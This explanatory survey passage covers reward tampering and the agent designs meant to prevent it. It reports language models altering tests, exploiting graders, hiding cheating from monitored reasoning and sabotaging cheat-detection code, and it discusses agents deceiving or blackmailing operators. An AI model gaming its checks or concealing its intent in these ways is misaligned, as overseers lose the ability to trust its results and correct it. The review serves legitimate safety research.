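The classic demonstration of an agent distorting its own observations is the 2017 tomato garden, where a bucket over the agent's head makes every plant look watered. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms in it, A2C and Rainbow, doing 20 runs of each at a million steps per run and discarding the worst quarter. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes.

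Neither algorithm builds a model of the garden, so neither could have worked out in advance what the bucket would do. Rainbow chose every move at random at first and reduced the share of random moves to 1% by step 900,000, so it had many chances to walk into the bucket by accident. It then learned to go there because the maximum reward followed. The garden and the agent's eyesight return to normal at the start of each episode, so the agent causes the fault again each time. Leike and colleagues did not blame the algorithms, which had no means of dealing with a misleading reward.

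Çağatan and Zhao put language models into the same garden and showed them the grid and the available moves, but did not explain the goal or the reward. GPT-5-mini had a high observed reward and a low hidden score, as one would expect from an agent using the bucket. But a model that doesn't know the goal may use the bucket without intending to cheat. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed reward and hidden score were identical, which suggests that it did not use the bucket.

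They also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in other gridworlds. In one, a boat is supposed to sail laps around a track and gets a reward whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. All the models learned to collect this reward by rocking back and forth over one tile. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0, while completing laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50. None of the models showed such a gap before training.

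The flaw in the boat race was there from the start, and the models found it almost immediately. Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration, because a model that can already read the grid heads for the nearest reward and then never samples a full lap. In another gridworld, a prompt urging the model to explore first only delayed the result. Adding randomness to the model's choice of words either changed nothing or made its output incoherent. The theoretical agents that try everything would eventually have found both the full laps and every way to break the reward channel.

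### Language models that change their own tests

Developers often train and evaluate language models on programming tasks by running tests on the code they write. A model that can edit files and run programs may also have access to the tests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes exploits that training reinforces from those a model develops while working on a task, after its parameters are fixed. A model can develop the second kind through trial and error on that task alone only if it makes its trials within the same conversation.

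The best-known early study is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then tested it on a task designed so that it could edit a copy of the code that computed its reward. The model had not been trained on this task, so it had to work out this last step for itself. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, and in 7 of those 45 it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A model without the earlier training never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

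In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a case that arose during ordinary training. A model learned to pass coding tasks by ending the program before all the tests had run or by making the testing software skip them. Both methods relied on bugs that the engineers had overlooked, and training rewarded the model for using them. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting and often stated that it was going to cheat. When the researchers penalized such thoughts, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

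METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour in finished models the same year. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks but in 8 of 1,087 attempts at another. METR thought this might be partly because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. In one attempt, o3 searched the running program for the answer the grader had already computed and returned it as its own. o3 cannot have learned that trick by chance during the attempt, although its training may well have rewarded similar ones.

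In a later 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat on coding tests, so it did not have to discover them by chance. They then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect such cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehavior, but the model still cheated.

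According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of findings from Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, used two reward-hacking methods that no earlier model had used. One task was to make a training program run faster. The model noticed that one function ran outside the part that the grader timed, and it moved all the work there. In the other task, it found the data that the grader would use to test its forecasts and trained its forecasting program on them. In both cases the model found an existing weakness and left the grader's code alone. Because it did this while working on the evaluation, the behaviour suggests reasoning about the set-up, but it is little evidence of what earlier training had encouraged.

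Anthropic has since written that such behaviour becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage the behaviour. This approach treats faulty tasks as the main problem, which fits the OpenAI case well.

### Access to the grader

Through training, a model can learn to exploit faults in its grader without tampering with it, even when the grader works as written. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to criticize answers and rewarded it for making the same points as human critics. At first the score measured only how many of the human points the model covered, so it wrote far too many criticisms. After the researchers changed the score, the model eventually began repeating the same criticism. They then instructed the grader to check for repetition first.

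*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this with a small puzzle. A model has to turn six digits into a 12-digit answer of ones and twos, but the grader checks only the last two digits. A model that works out those two and guesses the other ten will get the whole answer right only once in 1,024 tries on average. It still gets the same full reward as a model that works out all 12, so the reward gives it no incentive to solve the whole puzzle.

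In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), by contrast, the researchers let the model change the test program. During training, the model replaces the checks with print statements that can never fail. This is plainly tampering, and the model itself causes the fault. But the researchers gave it this permission deliberately, to study what happens inside the model. They note that real coding systems don't usually allow this, and that withholding the permission would be simpler than their own remedy.

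The same reservation applies to most of these experiments, because researchers supplied the button, the television, the bucket and REALab's movable blocks. The results show what learning agents do when they have an opportunity to exploit their reward signal, not how often real systems provide one. The bugs in OpenAI's training run and the broken Pong emulator are better evidence on that question because nobody planned them.

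### What the agent was trying to do

Learning why an agent did something is harder still. A gridworld used by Çağatan and Zhao contains a tile that may shut the agent down, which a safe agent should neither disable nor avoid. Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved a nearly perfect safety score by walking straight into the tile. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an object to collect and, when it got stuck there, concluded that it must have picked the object up. The score would have been the same if the model had understood the off-switch and accepted it.

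Metoyer's first study counted any agent that pressed the button more than five times per episode as a habitual tamperer. All 80 agents qualified, but the threshold was too low to be informative, since an agent acting at random presses 91 times. The results with a penalty on each press are more informative. With a penalty of 0.01, a perfect planner on the simplified grid would still press once at the start and then walk to the goal. The trained agents pressed on about 4% of their steps throughout long episodes and mostly failed, which is not how an agent with a plan for the button would behave.

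With language models, researchers can also vary what they tell the model about their wishes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five versions of a prompt. One asks the model to exploit the tests because this will help the developers find weaknesses, another says that only passing matters, and a third is neutral. The other two forbid exploits, and one of these adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. A model that edits a test after the first prompt is following instructions, so the same edit is much better evidence that it puts the score above the developers' wishes when it comes after a clear prohibition.

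A model's written reasoning can show its plan directly, as it did in OpenAI's training run, but only as long as nothing in training teaches the model to hide it. METR asked o3 ten times whether its cheating matched what the user wanted, and o3 answered no every time. So o3 could tell the difference, at least when asked, and ignorance of the designer's intention does not explain its cheating.

None of these experiments recorded an agent interfering with its reward channel to find out what its reward depends on, which is the central step in Cohen's argument. The simpler agents have no hypotheses to test and repeat whatever behaviour happened to be rewarded. The language models can form such hypotheses, but the ones that cheated usually had an easier way to check them than interfering with the reward channel, such as reading the grader's source code.

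## Letting a mentor choose the risky experiments

An agent learning about a dangerous world can hand control to a mentor in situations it doesn't understand, then watch what the mentor does and what happens, instead of trying everything itself. Several theoretical agents work this way. They differ in when they hand over control, which determines how well each design protects the reward channel.

### Asking when there is much to learn

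Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee after proving that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything. Mentee has beliefs about which environment it is in and about how its mentor chooses actions. At each step, it either lets the mentor act or exploits, meaning it follows the plan with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. It updates its beliefs about the environment after every step, but updates its beliefs about the mentor only after the mentor acts.

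Mentee is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn more. Like the later knowledge-seeking agents, it measures information gain by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones. Each of its hypotheses pairs an environment with a mentor's policy, so it also counts what it learns about the mentor. If it is undecided between two such pairs and then becomes 90% sure of one, it has gained about 0.53 bits.

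Mentee can't know the gain in advance, so it averages over its own predictions of what the mentor will do and how the world will respond. It does this for handovers of every length m, counted in steps, and each length adds to its chance of deferring now:

1/(m²(m+1)) × min(1, η × expected gain / m)

The designer sets the constant η. Each length m contributes m such terms, one based on the gain expected now and the others on the gain expected at each of the previous m − 1 steps. The older terms make Mentee likely to keep deferring once it has started, even if the expected gain drops partway through. Length m can contribute at most 1/(m(m+1)), and these maximums add up to 1 over all lengths, so the total is a valid probability.

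Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring goes to zero and its value is, in the limit, at least as high as its mentor's. Both results require a computable environment and initial beliefs with finite entropy. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but its policy must be among those Mentee considers. Mentee must also not become more and more farsighted, which it won't if each step's reward counts a fixed fraction less than the one before.

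As with BayesExp, finite entropy means that Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. If its chance of deferring kept returning to some fixed level above zero, Mentee would expect to gain at least a fixed amount of information each time, and the total would be infinite. The expected gain must therefore shrink toward zero, so Mentee becomes able to predict what would happen if the mentor took over. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would predict that and change its own.

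Mentee also ran in the simulation where the other agents explored until they fell into traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The rewards were at least five moves from the start. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps. A mentor that moves at random is easy to beat, but Mentee did learn from it without falling into traps. When Mentee deferred, the mentor sometimes led it away from a source of reward, and it was slow to return.

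### What Mentee still tries by itself

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is safe only when exploring. If it generalizes badly from what it has seen, it could still destroy itself while exploiting.

This is a serious gap for the reward channel, because the plan with the highest expected reward may include an experiment. In the earlier example, an agent gets a reward of 0.6 a step from honest work and can use one step to test whether its reward depends on the camera image. Mentee's discount factor in the simulation was 0.99 per step, a horizon of 100 steps, which makes the test worthwhile if the proximal model has a probability above about 1.5%. Mentee would count the test as exploitation and could run it without asking anyone.

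### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, changed how the agent plans. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%. It rates each plan by the lowest value that any of these models gives it, and chooses the plan with the highest rating:

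chosen plan = the π that maximizes min V_ν(π), with the minimum over the models ν it has kept

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and computes how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random positive margin, the mentor acts for that step. The agent also defers whenever its best plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent, like Mentee, eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability that it defers goes to zero.

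The pessimistic agent judges the camera test differently. Suppose it has 100 steps left, gives the proximal model a 10% probability, and keeps both models.

| Plan | Total if the proximal model is true | Total if the distal model is true | Expected total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Test once, then act on the result | 99 | 59.4 | 63.4 | 59.4 |
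| Fool the camera throughout | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes expected reward runs the test, but the pessimist works honestly. Even with a longer horizon, the test loses 0.6 in the worst case and gains nothing, because the result would not change what the agent does next. The pessimist therefore places no value on what it might have learned from the test. This breaks the second of the six premises in Cohen's argument, that the agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.

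This works only if the agent keeps the distal model. If it gave the proximal model a probability of 97% and β were 95%, it would keep only the proximal model, and its best plan would be to fool the camera. Cohen and Hutter call their version of this argument informal and say readers should demand more rigour from it than from the worrying argument they are answering.

### The first act of tampering

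Their main safety theorem is rigorous, and it reverses the reasoning of the Try Everything lemma. In that lemma, the robot had to yank its camera cable again because the next yank might lead to maximal reward forever. The pessimist avoids even a first yank because it might lead to zero reward forever.

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the robot yanking the cable. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be an imagined world that behaves like μ until E happens and then gives no reward ever again. As long as E has not happened, both worlds predict every observation equally well, so no amount of experience makes μ_E less likely relative to μ. If β is high enough for the agent to keep μ_E, every plan that brings about E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

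1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the probability the agent initially gave to the imagined world.

The theorem requires the true world to be among the agent's models and the true rewards to stay above some positive minimum. Some program must also be able to recognize E from the history and the current action, within the same time and memory limits as the agent's models. The designers don't have to write that program or even think of E, which helps when they can't list in advance all the ways a robot might tamper with its reward. From the same construction, Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action its mentor would never take.

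The protection covers only new actions, so a familiar action can still go wrong by chance. Suppose the robot has backed past the shelf a thousand times and this time happens to knock its camera. The theorem doesn't prevent this accident, because nothing in the robot's history or chosen action distinguished this occasion from the earlier ones. The theorem also doesn't cover a second act of tampering.

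### Taking only actions the advisor might take

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) limits the agent's actions more directly and gives numerical bounds on how much the agent loses. An example with two worlds shows why the agent needs an advisor. In one world, action a earns 1 at every step, and action b leads to a place where the agent earns 0 forever. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that has to find out which world it is in by trying an action can't do well in both.

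Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. It regularly draws one at random according to its beliefs and follows the best plan for that hypothesis. Before each action, it lets the advisor choose instead if even one remaining hypothesis rules out the advisor taking that action in the present state. Cohen and colleagues describe this as taking an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there, but the agent may also take an action it hasn't seen if no remaining hypothesis rules it out.

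The advisor must never take an action that reduces what the agent can earn in the long run, and must take a best action with at least some small probability. The agent then does nearly as well as the best possible policy, even if the advisor rarely does. Making the planning horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the bound on average loss per step by a factor of 10 and increases the number of delegations by about the same factor. Doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples the bound on the loss.

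This is a stronger performance guarantee than Mentee's, but it assumes that the reward channel works. Kosoy's agent sees the true state of the world and knows what reward goes with it. If the reward were instead a camera reading, and covering the lens gave the highest reward, the guarantee would require an advisor who sometimes covers the lens, because the second condition requires her to sometimes take the best action.

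### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's method also needs a finite number of states, but a real robot never sees exactly the same room twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent apply what the mentor did in one situation to similar ones. At each step, every action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake. The agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities high for the actions it takes, which is its chance of getting through the whole run without such a mistake. It never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

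Asking for help is provably not enough by itself. If the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The agent never asks about most kinds of situation, so it has to guess in them, and the small risks of guessing add up.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, and if advice carries over between similar situations. The second condition, which they call local generalization, is

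| safety of m(x) in x − safety of m(x′) in x | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where m(x) is what the mentor does in situation x and L is a constant. The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action. It then looks for the most similar situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that action. If even that one is too different, it asks again. The learning algorithm keeps wrong predictions rare, and asking keeps each one from being very dangerous. As the run gets longer, both the added risk of catastrophe over the whole run and the share of steps with a question go to zero.

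*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that also has to earn reward in a world where its actions have lasting effects. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This is stricter than the comparison for Mentee and the pessimistic agent, which starts from the agent's current state. Under that comparison, Mentee still meets its guarantee after falling into a trap, because its mentor could do no better from there.

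Over T steps, the bounds on the agent's shortfall and on its number of questions both grow roughly as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, so the result is much weaker for complicated worlds.

| Dimensions | Growth of the bound on questions | Share of a million steps, leaving out constants |
|---|---|---|
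| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3% |
| 3 | T^(7/8) | 18% |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 93% |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest giving the agent recorded data to start from. They also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

Unusually, the agent in both papers never uses the reward signal, so a false reward can't mislead it and it has nothing to gain by producing one. The 2025 guarantee covers the intended reward as well as the observed one, because the agent behaves the same way whatever the reward is. But the agent has to see the true state of the world. If a photograph of clean tiles hangs in front of the robot's only camera, the room looks familiar, so the robot doesn't ask for help and does what its mentor would do on a clean floor.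 Because the agent ignores the reward, it also can't discover that another way of working would be better than the mentor's.

### When the mentor makes the mistake

A mentor can damage the reward channel without knowing it. Suppose a caretaker mentoring the robot wipes its lens and leaves the camera pointing at a clean corner. The observed reward rises to 1.0. Worlds in which tilting the camera leads to zero reward forever would have deterred the pessimist, but the caretaker's mistake has ruled them out. The robot now has a precedent for tilting the camera and evidence that this raises the observed reward. Mentee would learn the same thing. The agent that ignores reward might copy the caretaker's mistake, but a higher reading would give it no reason to repeat the mistake.

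Plaut and colleagues (2024) say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to give up an application if no such mentor exists. To protect a reward channel, the mentor also needs to understand what the sensors measure. This is difficult, especially because these agents mostly defer in situations that are new to them, which may also be new to the mentor.

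The mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this would be better than Mentee if the mentor could recognize the danger. But they expect that in complex environments a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are too complicated or unfamiliar to try, and might not recognize when the agent had begun one.

### Harmless steps that add up

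A series of actions can also tamper with the reward when no single action would. The pessimist's theorem partly covers this, because E can depend on the whole history. For example, E could be the moment when many small nudges have turned the camera past 40 degrees. But the theorem limits only the chance that the agent takes the last step.

Cohen and Hutter give an example of why this matters. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2. They prove that the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. An observer of the choices will therefore eventually become 99% sure that they don't come from a fair coin. The mentor alone would probably never have caused this. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because if the agent is sufficiently pessimistic, the mentor will probably make the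 choice of heads that brings the observer to 99%.

The same could happen to a camera. Suppose the mentor nudges it left and right equally often, and the view to the right contains more clean tiles. Each nudge to the right has a precedent, so the robot can make more of them than the mentor would. The robot may stop just short of 40 degrees, and then the mentor's next nudge to the right takes the camera past that point.

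### What caution costs

The safety bound is useful only if 1 − β is much smaller than the initial probability of the imagined world in which E is fatal. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts with a high probability on the true world. Suppose this probability is one half and that, as in the earlier calculation, each extra bit of description halves a model's probability. If describing E takes ten extra bits, keeping the risk of E below 1% requires a β of about 99.9995%. If it takes 30 extra bits, 1 − β has to be about one in 200 billion.

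Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with a β of 99% could still outperform people. They suspect that people very often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real given their observations. That seems plausible, but this agent would be much less pessimistic than the one in the calculation. An agent that takes one-in-a-million possibilities seriously will find far fewer patterns certain enough to use and will have to ask for help much more often before it can act alone. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments from 2003 in which an agent that always assumed the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. They prove that their agent eventually matches its mentor at any β below 1, but they have no bound on how long this takes.

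They also don't have a practical algorithm for a powerful pessimistic agent. Even with a simple set of models, the agent has to compare every plan across all the models it keeps.

### Pessimism about a reward model

Some researchers have applied pessimism to the narrower problem of choosing among a language model's answers. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N answers, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is used. A larger N raises the chance that at least one answer scores highly only because of an error in the reward model.

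*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a curiosity method called Random Network Distillation to this problem. The original method trains one network to imitate another whose settings are random and fixed. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar inputs, so its error shows how unfamiliar an input is. A curious agent seeks out unfamiliar inputs, whereas the adapted method treats them with caution. The paper includes a proof that this improves on ordinary best-of-N sampling in a simplified setting, which is not meant as a realistic model of language or of reward models.

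Another approach is to use several reward models. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) lists this approach among related work. The pessimistic version gives each answer the lowest score that any of the models assigns.

Neither approach has a mentor to ask when every answer looks doubtful. Both are also pessimistic only about errors that show up as unfamiliar answers or as disagreement between reward models. Taking the lowest of several scores would probably not have helped with the language model that kept mentioning "AI", because all four independent reward models in that experiment favoured its better answers.

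## Removing the motive or the opportunity to experiment on the reward

A designer may have no mentor who understands the sensors well enough to protect them. Other proposals try to build an agent that gains nothing by testing its reward, or that can't run the test. Cohen's argument that a capable agent would test its reward and then seize control of it needs all six of its premises, so it doesn't apply to a design that reliably violates one of them. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* reviews several such designs and raises concerns about each.

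### Counting only the next few rewards

An agent is myopic if it cares only about rewards in the near future. In the earlier calculation, an agent that gives the proximal model a 10% probability needs 16 steps to make up the reward it loses by testing, so it will keep working if it looks only ten steps ahead. The premise that an agent loses little by testing is false for a myopic agent, because even one step is a large share of what it cares about.

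But myopia removes only the motive to learn about tampering. An agent that looks one step ahead will still fool the camera if it already gives the proximal model a probability above 60%. An accident, such as a moth on the lens, could have raised the probability that high.

A myopic agent can't do work whose benefits come later, such as waxing a floor to keep it clean. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen accepted that supervised learning, where a program learns to give correct labels, could count as very myopic reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues recover some foresight by rewarding the agent for an overseer's approval, but the agent then looks ahead only as far as the overseer does.

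Short-term rewards don't guarantee short-term goals either. *Non-myopia stories* imagines an AI rewarded at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day. If its developers built it from a language model, it might start simulating a person who makes long-term plans. Myopia also doesn't correct an agent's misunderstandings. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, an agent that means to imitate people sees someone buying paperclips, concludes that people acquire paperclips, and turns the universe into paperclips.

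### A room whose door ends the episode

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI works in episodes with a fixed number of steps and maximizes only the current episode's reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types replies and rewards. The operator can press a button to leave, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

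Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest work earns 0.6 a step. If the agent persuades the operator to leave after ten steps and do it a favour outside, it earns 6 instead of 60. If it waits until the last step, it loses nothing, but the favour comes too late to affect the episode's rewards, and the agent doesn't care about rewards in the next episode. The design therefore targets the premise that an agent with enough possible actions can probably find a way to achieve almost anything, by providing a theoretical reason why interfering outside can't help in time.

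Inside the room, the agent can still experiment on the operator. It may learn which false arguments convince him, and using them would raise its reward within the episode. Cohen and colleagues think people could survive and correct such deception, for instance by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They worry more about blackmail, where the agent threatens to cause damage outside, but they think the operator could defeat most threats by doing nothing unusual after he leaves.

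Another problem is that the rewards of a finished episode remain in the computer's memory. The agent might believe that the stored number is what counts, and trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes it. If nobody has ever altered the memory, the agent can't rule out this belief from experience. The causal influence diagram for the room shows no path from the outside world to the episode's rewards, but the agent plans with its own model, which may include one.

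Cohen and colleagues propose making such models less probable from the start. Each of the agent's models can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a limited amount during one, and every extra cell of this limited memory lowers the model's prior probability. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can work out afterwards what happened there. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events during the episode, which presumably takes more memory. If it always does, a severe enough penalty makes the agent almost certain to end up planning only with models in which outside interference is useless.

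Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this assumption is preliminary. They compared the smallest successful neural networks for ten simulated control tasks. The widest layer had 8 to 24 units in tasks with two to four variables, but 400 and 1,600 units in two tasks with 24 variables. The difference between those last two suggests that width also depends on how hard the task is. They did not test whether a model needs more memory to represent an outside world in addition to the same room.

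The guarantee also covers only the long run. For the early period, there is an informal argument that the agent will learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. BoMAI leaves exploration to a mentor for whole episodes. Nobody could run it as described, because it has to simulate the entire world. A practical version could suggest a cancer treatment from inside the room, but it would have no incentive to ensure that the treatment worked.

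### Ending learning before deployment

A designer could also let the agent learn during training and then stop giving it rewards. Suppose the agent knows this and maximizes the reward it would have received. The distal and proximal models then predict the same observations whatever the agent does, so no experiment can distinguish them. Cohen counts this as another way to break the premise that the agent gives up little by testing, since by convention a test that doesn't exist would require giving up an infinite amount.

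However, the agent may tamper without testing. Suppose it gives the proximal model a 10% probability. Honest work is worth 0.6 a step and fooling the camera only 0.1, so it won't abandon the work. But if it can hold the paper over the lens while it works, it expects

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64

and will do both. Cohen expects a very capable agent to pursue both goals in this way. That may be tolerable if the work still gets done and nobody needs the camera, but the agent would also have reason to stop people from removing the paper.

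Developers usually fix a language model's parameters before they release it, which looks like the same design, but a fixed policy can still respond to what its history contains. AIXI is a fixed policy, and its beliefs change only because its history gets longer. A language model can similarly try something, read the result in its context, and act on it. For example, OpenAI's o3 searched a running program for the grader's answer while its parameters stayed fixed.

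Freezing the model's parameters prevents training from reinforcing what worked, but the model can still learn within a task. To prevent that too, the designer would have to keep every sign of success out of the context, including test results and a user's thanks. The model may also keep experimenting when it no longer has any use for the results, because training rewarded experimenting.

An agent that can't learn about its goal can't adapt to a new user or discover that it has misunderstood the old one. Cohen expects continual learning to be so useful that few developers will give it up without a good reason.

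A less drastic option is the counterfactual agent, which uses only the rewards it would have seen under a fixed, safe policy. Cohen points out that if this policy never interferes with the reward channel, the agent's relative confidence in the two models never changes. The agent can keep learning about the rest of the world, but it stays as uncertain about the reward as it was at the start.

### Choosing at random among good plans

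An agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan is especially likely to pick one whose score comes from an error. Jessica Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates with the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer takes plans from a trusted source, such as what a person might do, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from some top fraction. If it keeps the top 1%, it is at most 100 times as likely as the trusted source to produce any given plan.

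Suppose the mopping robot has 1,000 equally likely plans. One of them tilts the camera, which gives it the highest observed reward but an intended reward of 0. The other 999 leave the camera alone, and their rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Plans the robot chooses among | Chance that it tilts the camera | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 0.2% | 0.75 |
| Top 100 | 1% | 0.94 |
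| Top 32 | 3% | 0.95 |
| Top 10 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 1 | 100% | 0 |

Being more selective helps until the bad plan makes up too much of what is left. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result for corrupted rewards. Their agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If q of N states are corrupt, they set δ = 1 − √(q/N), and the agent's average loss per step is at most

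1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

With one corrupt state in 1,000, this is about 0.06, but an agent that settles on the highest reading can lose nearly 1. The result requires that high rewards are common and that the agent can reach any state and stay there.

Occasionally acting at random does not give the same protection. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to the same corrupt one, a random action will usually reach the corrupt one. Choosing randomly among whole plans can fail in the same way if nearly all the high-scoring plans have the robot collect its reward in the shower.

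Before it becomes cautious, the agent in this proof also runs every experiment, including stepping into the shower. The proof leaves out the possibility that the first shower breaks the sensor permanently. Every later reading would then be 1, and the agent would choose among states regardless of their quality.

A quantilizer that draws on human plans would seldom run the camera test, because people seldom do. Cohen says quantilizers break the premise that an agent acts rationally on the value of information, but he worries that this limits their ability. If only one human plan in a million solves a problem, the quantilizer has to choose from about the top millionth of plans to find it, and this can make a harmful plan a million times as likely as it is among human plans.

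### Staying close to what people do

Developers of language models use a related method. They start with a model trained to imitate human text, and then train it for reward while penalizing it for moving away from the original. If π₀ is the original policy and λ the strength of the penalty, they maximize

expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective, which gives each response y a probability proportional to

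π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/λ)

Suppose the original policy tilts the camera once in a million times, and tilting earns 1 where honest work earns 0.6. The new policy tilts it about 55 times in a million with λ = 0.1, and more than 99% of the time with λ = 0.02.

One advantage of the divergence over some other measures is that an action that is impossible under the original policy stays impossible. But the original policy is only a learned imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the method unreliable for advanced agents. A careful imitator can't be sure what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. An agent pursuing reward can seek out those actions.

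The proof reuses an idea from the theory of pessimistic agents. Let E be an event that has never happened. For each model of how people behave, there is a second model that agrees with it until E and then maximizes reward. Both fit all the evidence so far. If the second model takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the first one's probability. The agent can therefore wait for E and then maximize reward for any length of time, with a total divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits. More data on human behaviour doesn't reduce this divergence and only makes simple new events rarer, extremely slowly.

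They tested part of the argument by training an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the imitator the teacher had to stay close to. The teacher's reward was how positive the student sounded. With a divergence budget of 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each time. The teacher also removed blank lines to fit in more replies.

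The teacher used most of its budget in the first few replies, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral predicted more silence. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher managed to establish this silence only some of the time. A behaviour can fit that budget even if the imitator would produce it in only about one in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that such teachers are even that common in real conversations of this kind. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat one 89% of the time.

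This shows that an agent can turn an imitator toward behaviour people would hardly ever show. It doesn't show that reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, which the theory also requires, and the teacher never touched its reward channel. But the result is worrying where an agent can damage its reward channel in a single step. A limit of 10 nats allows the agent one test that the imitator would run only once in 22,000 times. If the paper stays over the lens by itself, keeping the camera covered uses up no more of that limit.

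Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns, and asks for help when these probabilities don't add up to 1. This approach again requires a mentor, and nobody has a practical version of it. Cohen and colleagues also accept that any agent that must avoid radically inhuman behaviour may give up some of what a superhuman intelligence could do.

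### Exploring only what can be undone

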